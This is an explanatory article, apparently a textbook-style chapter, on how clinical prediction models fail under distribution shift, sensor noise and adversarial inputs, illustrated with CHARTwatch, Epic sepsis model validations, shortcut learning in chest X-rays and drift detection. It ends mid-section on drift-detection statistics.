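# Distribution shift, sensor noise and adversarial inputs in clinical machine learning

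## What clinical models do and three ways their inputs can go wrong

A clinical machine-learning model is a computer program that uses information about a patient to make an estimate, usually of the probability that the patient has a disease or will develop one. Its developers collect records of past patients and what happened to them (the training data), and an algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers (its parameters) until the estimates fit those outcomes. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives examples of a simple and a complex model. The simple one is an ordinary regression that uses a few measurements to predict whether a patient will need a permanent stoma after surgery for bowel cancer. The complex one is a deep neural network, a much larger model that works on raw signals, and it detects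 atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm) from electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity) made while the rhythm was normal.

Such estimates are reliable only while new patients are similar to those in the training data and staff and instruments record their data in a similar way. New data can differ from the training data because patients or hospital practice have changed (distribution shift), because a measurement misrepresents the patient's body (sensor noise), or because someone has deliberately altered the input to produce a wrong output (an adversarial input).

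### One prediction, from bedside to alert

CHARTwatch, a warning system at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto, shows where each of these problems enters. *From compute to care* (Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues, 2022) describes how the system predicts which patients on a general medical ward will die in hospital or need intensive care. Nurses take temperatures and blood pressures, the laboratory reports blood tests, and the results go into the hospital's databases. Every hour a program pulls the latest values for each patient on the ward, averages them over six-hour windows, and fills gaps with the last known value. The model turns these numbers into a risk score, and two thresholds divide the scores into low, medium and high risk. When a patient's score is high, the system messages the ward doctors and the charge nurse on their phones, and staff are then supposed to check vital signs every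 four hours. With about 84 patients on the service, the system sent between two and three alerts a day.

Bad measurements enter at the start of this chain. The Toronto records contained a body temperature of 6,932 °C and a breathing rate of 20,147. The team clipped every value to the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data, which for temperature was 34.8 to 38.3 °C. Clipping keeps extreme values from breaking the calculation, but a mistyped 700 °C would reach the model as 38.3 °C, so a patient with a normal temperature would appear to have a fever.

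Distribution shift occurred while the team was still running the model silently, without sending alerts. The hospital switched to a more sensitive test for troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, and the team had to rescale the new results because they were on a different scale. Then COVID-19 changed which patients were on the ward, where they were placed and which doctors looked after them. The team extended the silent run by six months.

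Pou-Prom and colleagues report no attack. An attacker would have to change a value in the source database or on its way to the model. The team kept its server inside the hospital's private network and wrote its code to reduce the risk of malicious database commands. A model that accepts images or text from outside the hospital is much more exposed to attack.

### Counting right and wrong alerts

Sepsis, in which an infection leads to organ failure, gives a realistic case for the standard measures of performance. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. The model comes from Epic Systems, a maker of hospital record software, and 731 hospitals were using it in August 2025. It gives each patient a score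 from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. For the comparison, the researchers set the alert threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. Scaled to 1,000 encounters, the results from the University of Michigan look like this:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 25 | 163 | 188 |
| No alert | 16 | 796 | 812 |
| Total | 41 | 959 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags, here 25 of 41, or about 60%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag, here 796 of 959, or 83%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that are correct, here 25 of 188, or 13%. A nurse who has just received an alert needs the PPV, because applying sensitivity or specificity requires knowing whether the patient has the condition, which nobody knows yet.

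PPV also depends on how common the condition is. If sepsis became twice as frequent at Michigan while sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, there would be 49 correct alerts and 156 false ones, and the PPV would rise to 24% without any change to the model.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model with a high AUROC can still produce mostly false alerts. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, the sepsis model had an AUROC of 0.92, the best of the four sites, but 80% of its alerts were false, largely because fewer than 2% of the encounters involved sepsis. The results also depend on whether researchers count hospital stays or individual scores. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level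 Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* evaluated the same model and reported an AUROC of 0.86 and a PPV of 14.5% when each hospital stay was counted once. When every score was counted separately, the AUROC fell to 0.62 and the PPV to about 4%, or about 24 false alerts for each true one.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Calibration is how well the predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies, so about 10% of patients given a 10% risk should turn out to have the condition. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate the difference with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumor is malignant. Dividing all its estimates by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, but even a woman at extreme risk would then fall below any sensible threshold for cancer surgery. The actual model also underestimated risk, though to a lesser degree. In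 894 women it had an AUROC of 0.91, but there were 23% more cancers than the sum of its predicted probabilities.

Such an error changes treatment because the treatment threshold reflects a tradeoff between harms. Doctors often recommend more extensive surgery when ADNEX gives a probability of 10% or more, which amounts to accepting up to nine such operations on benign tumors for each one on a cancer. If the estimates are too low, some women whose true risk is above 10% will fall below the threshold and may not be offered that surgery. A threshold that works at one hospital may also not suit another. The score at which the Epic model caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, even though each site had tuned the model on its own past patients.

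### Why the cause matters

A speckled X-ray may come from a failing detector or from someone who added a calculated pattern, and the image alone may not show which. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), a catalogue from Microsoft and Harvard, sorts failures by whether anyone intended them. It lists noisy images and distribution shifts as unintentional failures and perturbation attacks as intentional ones. In its example of a perturbation attack, an attacker adds noise to an X-ray, which changes the model's classification from normal to abnormal.

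Distribution shift and sensor noise are both unintentional, but they need different remedies. After a distribution shift, the new data are accurate and the model is out of date, so someone has to adjust the model. If a sensor is faulty, the model may still be good, so it makes more sense to repair the signal or discard the reading than to retrain the model on the output of, for example, a loose electrode.

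Unlike distribution shift or sensor noise, an attacker can study a defense and look for a way around it. Different people also handle attacks. Siva Kumar and colleagues report that Microsoft's machine-learning engineers have a threat model, a statement of what an attacker knows, can change and wants, to help them identify threats before they put a system into use. The company's security incident responders, they report, have a standard process for classifying the weaknesses that are found. Ordinary security checks can miss these attacks because there may be no break-in to detect; the person who submits a doctored image may use the same channel, with the same permissions, as any legitimate user.

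European law makes a similar distinction. For high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act, the summary in the European Commission's *Article 15* lists resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies separately from cybersecurity, which covers adversarial examples and tampering with training data. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) likewise places distribution shifts under non-adversarial robustness.

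The categories overlap. A new scanner changes both the instrument and the distribution of images that reach the model. Toronto's troponin test arguably improved measurement, but it was still a shift for a model trained on the old scale. Noise can also shift, as when a hospital buys cheaper sensors and every recording gets a little worse. Attackers can act before a model is in use by tampering with its training data. Siva Kumar and colleagues cite an experiment on a model for dosing warfarin, a blood thinner, in which researchers added malicious records to the training data at a rate of 8% and changed the dose by about 75% for half the patients. Sorting cases by cause is still the more useful way, because it helps a hospital decide whether to call the data scientists, the equipment technicians or the security team, though a single incident may need more than one of them.

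### Average-case and worst-case error

The difference between accident and intent also has a mathematical form, which Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, set out. Write $x$ for a patient's data, $y$ for the true outcome and $h(x)$ for the model's output. A loss function $\ell$ gives the cost of each answer, in the simplest case 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The expected error of the model under a distribution $P$ of patients is then

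$$R_P(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(h(x),y)\big].$$

This is the average loss over all the patients whom $P$ describes. Nobody can observe all of them, so developers take the average over a sample of $N$ patients instead:

$$\hat R(h) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell(h(x_i),y_i).$$

The estimate is good for patients who come from $P$. Under distribution shift, patients come from another distribution $Q$, and the quantity that matters to them is $R_Q(h)$, which can be much larger. For example, CHARTwatch's developers chose the alert threshold to give a PPV of 40% on their validation data, counting transfers to a higher-care unit or to palliative care as outcomes too. The PPV was 31% in the silent test and 27% in live use. The ranking of patients did not get worse, since the AUROC for the same outcomes rose from 0.735 to 0.768. One known difference is that the validation data excluded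 very short and very long stays, while the later data included them. Good care may also have lowered the live PPV, because a patient whom staff rescue after an alert counts as a false alarm.

Sensor noise adds a random disturbance $\delta$, drawn from some distribution $r$, to the patient's data. The natural measure is again an average, now over disturbances as well as patients:

$$R_{\text{noise}}(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim r}\big[\ell(h(x+\delta),y)\big].$$

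An attacker does not draw $\delta$ at random. Given a set $\Delta$ of permitted changes, for instance all those too small for a radiologist to notice, the attacker picks the most damaging one, and the average over disturbances gives way to a maximum (strictly a supremum, written sup):

$$R_{\text{adv}}(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\sup_{\delta\in\Delta}\ell(h(x+\delta),y)\Big].$$

Random noise and adversarial inputs can cause errors at very different rates. If a scan has 10,000 possible small alterations, equally likely by chance, and exactly one flips a correct diagnosis, random noise causes an error once in 10,000 times. An attacker who can find that alteration causes an error every time. A model can therefore pass every test with random noise and still be vulnerable to attack. Robey and colleagues note that training on randomly disturbed data does not make models robust enough to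 small perturbations.

Training a model to withstand worst-case perturbations tends to lower its accuracy on ordinary inputs, and even finding the worst perturbation is computationally hard for a neural network. A hospital whose main problem is patients moving during an ECG would be accepting these drawbacks to protect against events that almost never happen by chance. As a compromise, Robey and colleagues propose requiring the model to withstand all but a small fraction, $\rho$, of perturbations. This looks well suited to accidental noise, but less so to a capable attacker, who will search for the perturbations that the method ignores.

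### Which failures researchers have studied

Researchers use the word "robustness" for resistance to these problems and several others. *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare* (Balendran, Beji and colleagues, 2025) found eight meanings across 274 studies. Three correspond roughly to the causes above: altered or disturbed inputs, external data and domain shift, and adversarial attacks. The other five concern missing data, wrong labels in the training data, outcomes too rare to learn from easily, unstable choices of input variables, and sensitivity to how the developers specified and trained the model.

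Many studies covered more than one model or kind of data, so the reviewers counted 526 combinations of medical specialty, data type, model type and robustness concept. Disturbed inputs were the most common concern, at 27% of the total. Adversarial attacks came up in 22% of the applications that used images and 7% of those that used physiological signals such as ECGs, and only for deep-learning models. The reviewers found only one study of attacks on clinical notes. Missing data came up mainly for models that use clinical records, where it made up 20% of the applications.

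Balendran and colleagues explain the pattern by noting that an adversarial perturbation is supposed to leave the input looking the same to a human, which makes obvious sense for a picture or an ECG trace but much less for a table of laboratory values. Convenience probably plays a part too, since the reviewers link the large number of lung studies to public collections such as ChestX-ray8, which has 108,948 chest X-rays.

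The percentages measure what researchers chose to study, which may have little to do with how often each failure harms patients. The search relied mostly on the words "robust", "noise" and "perturbation", so it may have missed work that described the same problems as questions of stability or reliability. The reviewers also excluded papers that only proposed a new way of generating attacks, which makes the adversarial literature look smaller than it is. They ran the main search in March 2023, before there was much work on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems that include today's language models. When they searched again for such models in October 2024, they found two eligible studies.

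## How changes in patients, hospitals and practice make models fail

The damage from a distribution shift depends on how the new distribution, $Q$, differs from the training distribution, $P$. The joint distribution $P(x,y)$ gives the probability that a patient has data $x$ and outcome $y$, and it factors in two ways:

$$P(x,y)=P(x)\,P(y\mid x)=P(y)\,P(x\mid y).$$

The first product describes how common each kind of patient is and how likely they are to have the outcome. The second describes how common the outcome is and the characteristics of patients with and without it.

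Under covariate shift, $P(x)$ changes and $P(y\mid x)$ stays the same. A hospital might start to serve a town with older residents, but a 75-year-old with given test results runs the same risk as before. Under prevalence shift, $P(y)$ changes and $P(x\mid y)$ stays the same. For instance, pneumonia becomes more common in winter but looks the same on an X-ray. Under concept shift, $P(y\mid x)$ changes, so the same data imply a different risk, perhaps because a new drug saves patients who would once have died.

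Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*, link the choice between the first two descriptions to whether the inputs cause the outcome or the outcome causes the inputs. Age and smoking help to cause heart attacks, so the risk at a given age and smoking history plausibly stays the same when the mix of patients changes. Pneumonia causes the white patches on the X-ray, so the patches plausibly look the same when the number of cases changes.

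### What each kind of shift damages

Covariate shift can lower a model's AUROC even when all its risk estimates are correct. Suppose a model correctly gives half of a hospital's patients a 2% risk and the other half a 20% risk. Its AUROC is 0.73. At a second hospital, where nine in ten patients belong to the 20% group, the AUROC is 0.55, although both estimates are still correct. The AUROC falls because it measures how well the model separates patients who have the outcome from those who don't, which is harder when most patients have the same risk.

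Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model silently at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts. The AUROC was 0.89 over all 198,494 encounters but only 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. About two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home. Very few of those patients had sepsis, and including them raised the overall AUROC because they were easy to rank as low risk. A hospital that admits a larger share of its emergency patients would probably report a lower AUROC for the same model.

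A model stays calibrated under covariate shift only if its risk estimates are correct for the patients who have become more common. Those estimates are often wrong because such patients were rare in the training data. An ECG model moved from hospital machines to smartwatches is used on healthier people and with a new instrument, so there is even less reason to trust its probabilities.

Prevalence shift does different damage. Write $\pi_P$ and $\pi_Q$ for the share of patients with the condition in training and in use. By Bayes' rule, a patient's odds of having the condition are $P(x\mid y{=}1)/P(x\mid y{=}0)$ multiplied by the odds in the whole population, $\pi/(1-\pi)$. Prevalence shift leaves the first factor alone, so

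$$\frac{Q(y{=}1\mid x)}{Q(y{=}0\mid x)}=\frac{P(y{=}1\mid x)}{P(y{=}0\mid x)}\times\frac{\pi_Q/(1-\pi_Q)}{\pi_P/(1-\pi_P)}.$$

When prevalence changes but $P(x\mid y)$ does not, every patient's odds of disease change by the same factor. The ranking of patients by risk stays the same, and so do AUROC, sensitivity and specificity, which depend only on $P(x\mid y)$, but the predicted probabilities are wrong for everyone. Sepsis rates ranged from 2.2% to 7.1% among the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied. If a model is well calibrated at a hospital where the rate is 7.1%, a patient it gives a 20% risk would have a true risk of about 7% at a hospital where the rate is 2.2%.

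PPV changes too:

$$\text{PPV}=\frac{\text{sensitivity}\times\pi}{\text{sensitivity}\times\pi+(1-\text{specificity})\times(1-\pi)}.$$

A model with a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.90 has a lower positive predictive value (PPV) at a hospital where fewer patients have the condition. At a prevalence of 7.1%, it produces about 43 correct alerts and 93 false ones per 1,000 patients, a PPV of 31%. At a prevalence of 2.2%, it produces about 13 correct alerts and 98 false ones, a PPV of 12%. Staff at the lower-prevalence hospital would find less than a third as many cases while responding to almost as many alerts.

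The formula for the odds also shows that the kinds of shift overlap. When prevalence changes, the risk for a given $x$ changes too, which is concept shift in a loose sense. Jeanselme and colleagues avoid the overlap by reserving "concept shift" for cases where the mix of inputs stays the same.

Concept shift can damage any of the measures. If a new treatment halves the risk of death for everyone, the model still ranks patients as well as before, but its probabilities are twice as high as they should be. If the treatment helps only some patients, the ranking gets worse too. Toronto's switch to a new troponin test had a similar effect, because the same result now meant something different. Concept shift is also hard to notice before the outcomes are known, because the inputs may look entirely normal.

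Real events mix all of these changes. Within a few weeks, COVID-19 changed who was in hospital, how common severe infection was and what a fever was likely to mean. Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* describes a rise in sepsis alerts when the hospitals had fewer patients than usual. Nurses at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, said the volume of alerts felt untenable. The alert count does not show how many were false, since some patients with severe COVID-19 were in real danger of organ failure.

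### Models that recognize the hospital

A model can also learn a feature that correlates with a disease in the training data but has no medical connection to it. Researchers call this shortcut learning, and the best-known demonstrations used chest X-rays. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on pooled images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where about 34% showed pneumonia, and the US National Institutes of Health, where about 1% did. The network's AUROC was 0.93 on new images from the same two institutions and 0.82 on images from Indiana University.

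The researchers also found that a network could identify an image's hospital almost without error. In the pooled data, the hospital strongly predicted the correct label. Ranking the images by hospital alone gives an AUROC of about 0.86.

*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) found the same problem in models that detect COVID-19 from X-rays. Developers in a hurry had taken X-rays of infected patients from one collection and of uninfected patients from another. The models relied partly on text and markers at the edges of the image and on the patient's position, and they did much worse on images from other hospitals.

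In both cases, the lungs and the disease were the same everywhere, but the link between the hospital's marks and the diagnosis changed. For a model that relies on those marks, the move to a new hospital is therefore a concept shift. Ordinary testing cannot reveal the problem, because images held back from the training data carry the same marks. Adding a second hospital to the training data does not necessarily help. In Zech and colleagues' experiment, pooling data from two hospitals with very different rates of pneumonia made the shortcut useful for predicting the disease.

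A change of scanner can reduce accuracy even without such a striking shortcut. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (Borra, Dey and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 5,478 prostate MRI examinations from 13 European centers. When researchers trained a model on scans from one manufacturer or protocol and tested it on another, the AUROC fell by 0.05 on average.

### Changes in testing and coding

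In hospital records, the shortcut is often staff behavior. A doctor orders a lactate test, which helps to show how severe an infection is, because the patient looks ill, so the order predicts a bad outcome before the result is back. Jeanselme and colleagues call this pattern of who gets observed, when and with which tests "clinical presence". They show that a change in it is hard to classify because it can cause covariate shift and concept shift together. If a hospital starts to order tests differently while the patients and their true risks stay the same, the distribution of the recorded data changes (covariate shift). A given record also implies a different risk, because a missing test no longer means what it did (concept shift).

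Researchers used weekend admissions to intensive care at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston as a natural experiment, because patients who arrived at a weekend and went on to do well had fewer laboratory tests than similar patients who arrived on weekdays. They used 21 kinds of laboratory test from the first 24 hours to predict whether 31,692 patients would survive after that. They trained one set of models on weekday patients and another on weekend patients, then tested both on the same weekend patients. Weekend patients tend to have worse outcomes, so comparing accuracy on weekday and weekend patients would have mixed up that difference with the effect of the training data.

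Test-ordering habits vary from place to place, but hiding them from a model can make it transfer worse. Jeanselme and colleagues found that models that ignored the timing and choice of tests made worse predictions and transferred worse than a model that learned to predict the next round of tests along with survival. The evidence comes from one hospital and a fairly mild change, though. Moving the model to a hospital that orders the same tests for everyone on a fixed schedule would challenge it more, because the pattern of testing there would carry almost no information.

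A change in coding habits can alter a hospital's recorded outcomes even if its patients do not change. If the hospital starts billing more of its serious infections as sepsis, its recorded sepsis rate rises, and a model checked against those codes will appear to underestimate risk. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues, 2026) lists changes in coding practice, laboratory equipment, patient demographics and clinical practice among those that can degrade a model in use.

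Training a model to predict a badly chosen outcome can do harm even without distribution shift. Abdelqader and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that US health systems used to decide who should get extra care. Its developers trained it to predict future costs as a stand-in for future need. Black patients had cost less than equally ill white patients, largely because of unequal access to care, so the algorithm underestimated their need, and would have done so even for the patients it was trained on.

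### The first Epic Sepsis Model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. It was a regression model with fixed weights, and its predictors included antibiotic orders. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles et al., 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalizations at Michigan Medicine and found an AUROC of 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, the model raised an alert in 18% of hospitalizations but missed 67% of the 2,552 sepsis cases. About 12% of its alerts were correct. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis (7% of cases) whom doctors had not already treated promptly with antibiotics.

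In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, gave reasons for the fall other than different patients in Michigan. Epic had used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, and billing practices differ between hospitals and departments. It had also set the onset of sepsis at the time a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. A model can do well on such a test by detecting that a doctor already suspects sepsis. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and it removed scores produced after a clinician had acted. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two groups disagreed over definition and timing.

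Later work at the same university supported this explanation. According to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, the model's accuracy was no better than a coin toss when researchers used only data from before patients with sepsis had received tests or treatment. Even a model with a high AUROC is of little use if its warnings come after the doctor has drawn blood cultures.

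Differences between hospitals also mattered. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports on a study of nine hospitals in one network. The model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. Higher prevalence alone cannot explain this, since it would leave the AUROC unchanged and raise the PPV. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to tell from other illness in very sick patients. In the terms used above, $P(x\mid y)$ differed between the hospitals, and the sepsis rate was a sign of that difference.

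### The second version at four health systems

Epic's second version came out in 2022. It combines many small decision trees. Wong and colleagues' results from 2026 show how much it varied from site to site, even though all four had tuned it and the researchers applied one definition of sepsis throughout:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
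| Sepsis cases with onset in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that threshold | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

PPV depends on how common sepsis is as well as on the model's sensitivity and specificity, and the formula can separate these effects. After exclusions, sepsis was slightly more common in Michigan's encounters (4.1%) than in Emory's (3.5%), yet Michigan's PPV was only half as high. With Emory's specificity, it would have been about 30%. MetroHealth's PPV was low because sepsis was rare there. If sepsis had been as common as at Oregon (6.4%), about half of MetroHealth's alerts would have been correct instead of a fifth.

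Wong and colleagues think the model is better at finding infections that patients already have when they arrive than those that begin in the hospital. Michigan and Oregon are referral centers with complicated patients and long stays, and more of their sepsis cases began after the patient had left the emergency department. Dutta and colleagues' data from a single health system fit this explanation. For predictions over the next eight hours, the AUROC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

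The last row of the table is about testing habits. Epic advises against using the model's scores in the first hour unless the results of a complete blood count are available, because early scores without one are erratic. Hospitals differ in how fast they can draw and process blood. The researchers followed Epic's advice and left out patients who developed sepsis in that first hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. The published AUROCs do not cover them, and in practice the model gave them no reliable warning.

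### What shift does not explain

Some of the difference between an AUROC of 0.63 in 2021 and AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 in 2026 comes from a better model. At all four sites, the first version kept running silently after the second took over, so Wong and colleagues could compare the two on the same patients. The first version had AUROCs from 0.65 to 0.84 and PPVs from 7% to 14%, and the second performed better at every site. Shift between hospitals therefore cannot explain the gap between the versions. Local tuning may explain part of it, because only the second version had been fitted to each site. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* suggests that tuning does not explain the whole gap, since the untuned second version reached an AUROC of 0.86 at three hospitals near Boston when the researchers counted each stay once.

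The definition of sepsis can affect a model's measured AUROC about as much as the choice of hospital. Dutta and colleagues tested the same model on the same patients, changing only the definition. Under Sepsis-3, the most common definition in research and the one Epic used to train the model, 2.9% of encounters involved sepsis and the AUROC was 0.89. Under a definition based on Medicare's quality measure, the figures were 1.2% and 0.94, and under the CDC's surveillance definition, they were 2.0% and 0.85. The 0.09 range in AUROC is nearly as wide as the 0.10 gap between the best and worst sites in Wong and colleagues' study. Anyone who compares two published AUROCs for sepsis without checking the definitions could easily mistake the effect of different definitions for a distribution shift.

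Counting scores instead of stays makes a still larger difference, lowering the Boston-area AUROC to 0.62, because of how the usual analysis by stay picks its scores. It takes the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients who develop sepsis, ignoring any earlier false alarm, and the highest score of the whole stay for those who don't. Most patients without sepsis also had little time to set off a false alarm, since they went home after a median of 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis.

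The alternative was to check, for each hour of a stay, whether sepsis followed within the next eight hours. This is closer to what a nurse needs to know when an alert appears. When the researchers also simulated muting, in which an alert silences further alerts for eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.53. Patients who later developed sepsis often had early false alarms, which silenced later alerts that would have been useful.

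The figure of 0.62 is probably at the pessimistic end. Wong and colleagues still found AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.85 when they counted every score over a 12-hour horizon, and Dutta and colleagues found 0.84 over eight hours. Both groups had tuned the model locally. The Boston-area researchers also averaged separate AUROCs for each hour after admission. Nearly three-quarters of the sepsis there began within 12 hours, and a comparison within a single hour gives the model no credit for scoring new arrivals higher, though they are at higher risk. In all three studies, most individual alerts were false. In Wong and colleagues' data, only 2% to 4% of the scores above the threshold came within four hours of the onset of sepsis.

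The second version also seems to depend less than the first on what doctors already suspect. When Wong and colleagues moved the deadline from the onset of sepsis to the first order for antibiotics, lactate or cultures, the AUROCs fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Dutta and colleagues saw no drop under Sepsis-3 when they kept only scores from before the first order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics. When they kept only scores from before the first lactate order, however, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. This drop is hard to reconcile with Wong and colleagues' results, but the lactate restriction may have left a sicker and more uniform group of patients, which would lower the AUROC for the reason given earlier.

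Any test of a model already in use faces the problem that the model's alerts may have influenced the outcomes it is tested on. The definition of sepsis in Wong and colleagues' study requires a culture and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt a doctor to order both. The model could then help create the cases it is credited with predicting. The researchers found no change in sepsis rates after the second version went live, which is reassuring, but the first version had already been sending alerts at the same hospitals, so the earlier rates may have been affected too.

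### How often models lose accuracy elsewhere

Most models do somewhat worse at a new hospital, and a minority do much worse. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) covers 86 radiology algorithms that researchers had tested on outside data. Seventy performed worse than on their original data. On a scale from 0 to 1, performance fell by at least 0.05 for about half of the 86 and by at least 0.10 for about a quarter.

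*AI Models Fail External Hypothermia Validation* (Yesil, 2026) summarizes a systematic review of 28 studies of models that predict which patients will get too cold during surgery. The pooled C-index, which is equivalent to AUROC for yes-or-no outcomes, was 0.84 on the training data, 0.84 in internal validation and 0.76 in external validation. Differences between hospitals look like a better explanation for the drop than overfitting, which Yesil blames. Models that had memorized quirks of their training data should have done worse in internal validation, which tests them on other patients from the same hospital. This explanation is uncertain, because the pooled figures may come from different sets of studies.

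Performance varies more widely among models that predict delirium, a sudden state of confusion that is common in hospital patients. *Early prediction of incident delirium in traumatic brain injury* (2026) describes a model built on patients from one Boston hospital. Its AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.71 on a database from 208 other US hospitals, a relative loss of 14%. The paper cites earlier delirium models that lost between 9% and 18%. An older model for intensive care, PRE-DELIRIC, has had AUROCs from 0.60 to 0.84 in different groups of patients.

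These figures cover only models that someone tested elsewhere. *Predicting Adverse ICU Outcomes from Admission-Time Frailty and Nocturnal Sleep Fragmentation* cites an estimate that 14.7% of health-related machine-learning studies use independent external data. Models that have not been tested this way could be better or worse. Teams may be more willing to test a strong model, but the failure of a well-known product is also an attractive subject for a paper.

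*Prediction Models for In-Hospital Delirium Using Routinely Collected Electronic Health Record Data* (2026) reviewed 29 studies and found that more complex models were not consistently more accurate or more transportable. Only a minority of the models had been evaluated prospectively or tested in the hospital's workflow, and the studies reported calibration less consistently than AUROC.

Some models keep performing well over time. Dutta and colleagues trained their local version of the sepsis model on patients from early 2023, tested it from March to August 2024, and found no decline in its weekly AUROC. The test lasted only five and a half months, but the training data were already about a year old when it began.

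*AI Delirium Model Survives External Hospital Testing* (Yesil, 2026) summarizes a study in which the Mount Sinai health system in New York took a delirium model from The Mount Sinai Hospital and ran it live at Mount Sinai Morningside without retraining. The model reads clinical notes among other data. Patients at the second hospital were about three years older and differed in race, reasons for admission and rates of dementia. The AUROC was lower at the second hospital (0.91, against 0.94 at the first), but the PPV was higher (26%, against 19%). After the launch, detected delirium at Morningside rose from 9% to 20% of patients a month, even though the patients before the launch had been older and so, if anything, more prone to delirium.

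The two hospitals belong to the same health system and may have similar records and note-taking habits, so performance could drop more at an unrelated hospital. The alerts may also make the model seem more accurate than it is. According to Mount Sinai's *AI Model Improves Delirium Prediction, Leading to Better Health Outcomes*, an alert sends a specially trained team to assess the patient. Delirium is easy to miss, and a patient with a high score is more likely to get the examination that finds it. A delirious patient with a low score may go home undiagnosed and be counted as a correct prediction.

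## Detecting distribution shift before patient outcomes are known

Comparing a model's predictions with what happened to the patients is the surest way to find out whether it has become less accurate, but outcomes often arrive late. A team that predicts readmission within 30 days has to wait at least 30 days, and one that predicts cancer may wait for years. For an imaging model, a hospital may have to pay radiologists to label new images. The model's inputs and scores are available immediately, so many monitoring systems compare recent ones with older ones and raise an alarm when they differ.

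Only 9% of the AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after deployment, according to a review cited by Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*.

### Building a detector

A typical detector compares a reference window of older data with a window of new data. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) describes several detectors built for 239,235 chest X-rays from Trillium Health Partners, a hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario. In the test on the arrival of COVID-19, each window held 500 images from about 30 days, with a 30-day gap between the reference and the new data. A reference that moves forward with the new data, as this one did, can miss slow change,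 because each month may differ little from the one shortly before it. A fixed reference, such as the data a hospital used to validate the model, avoids that problem but may cause an alarm every flu season.

Images have too many pixels to compare directly, so the next step is to compress them. Kore and colleagues reduced each X-ray to 512 numbers with an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress an image into a short list of numbers and reconstruct the image from them. They also tried using the diagnostic model's probabilities for 14 findings, both alone and combined with the autoencoder's numbers.

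The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares the windows on one number at a time, such as a risk score. Let $F_{\text{ref}}(s)$ be the share of patients in the reference window with a score of $s$ or less, and $F_{\text{new}}(s)$ the same share in the new window. The test uses the largest gap between them:

$$D=\sup_s\big|F_{\text{ref}}(s)-F_{\text{new}}(s)\big|.$$

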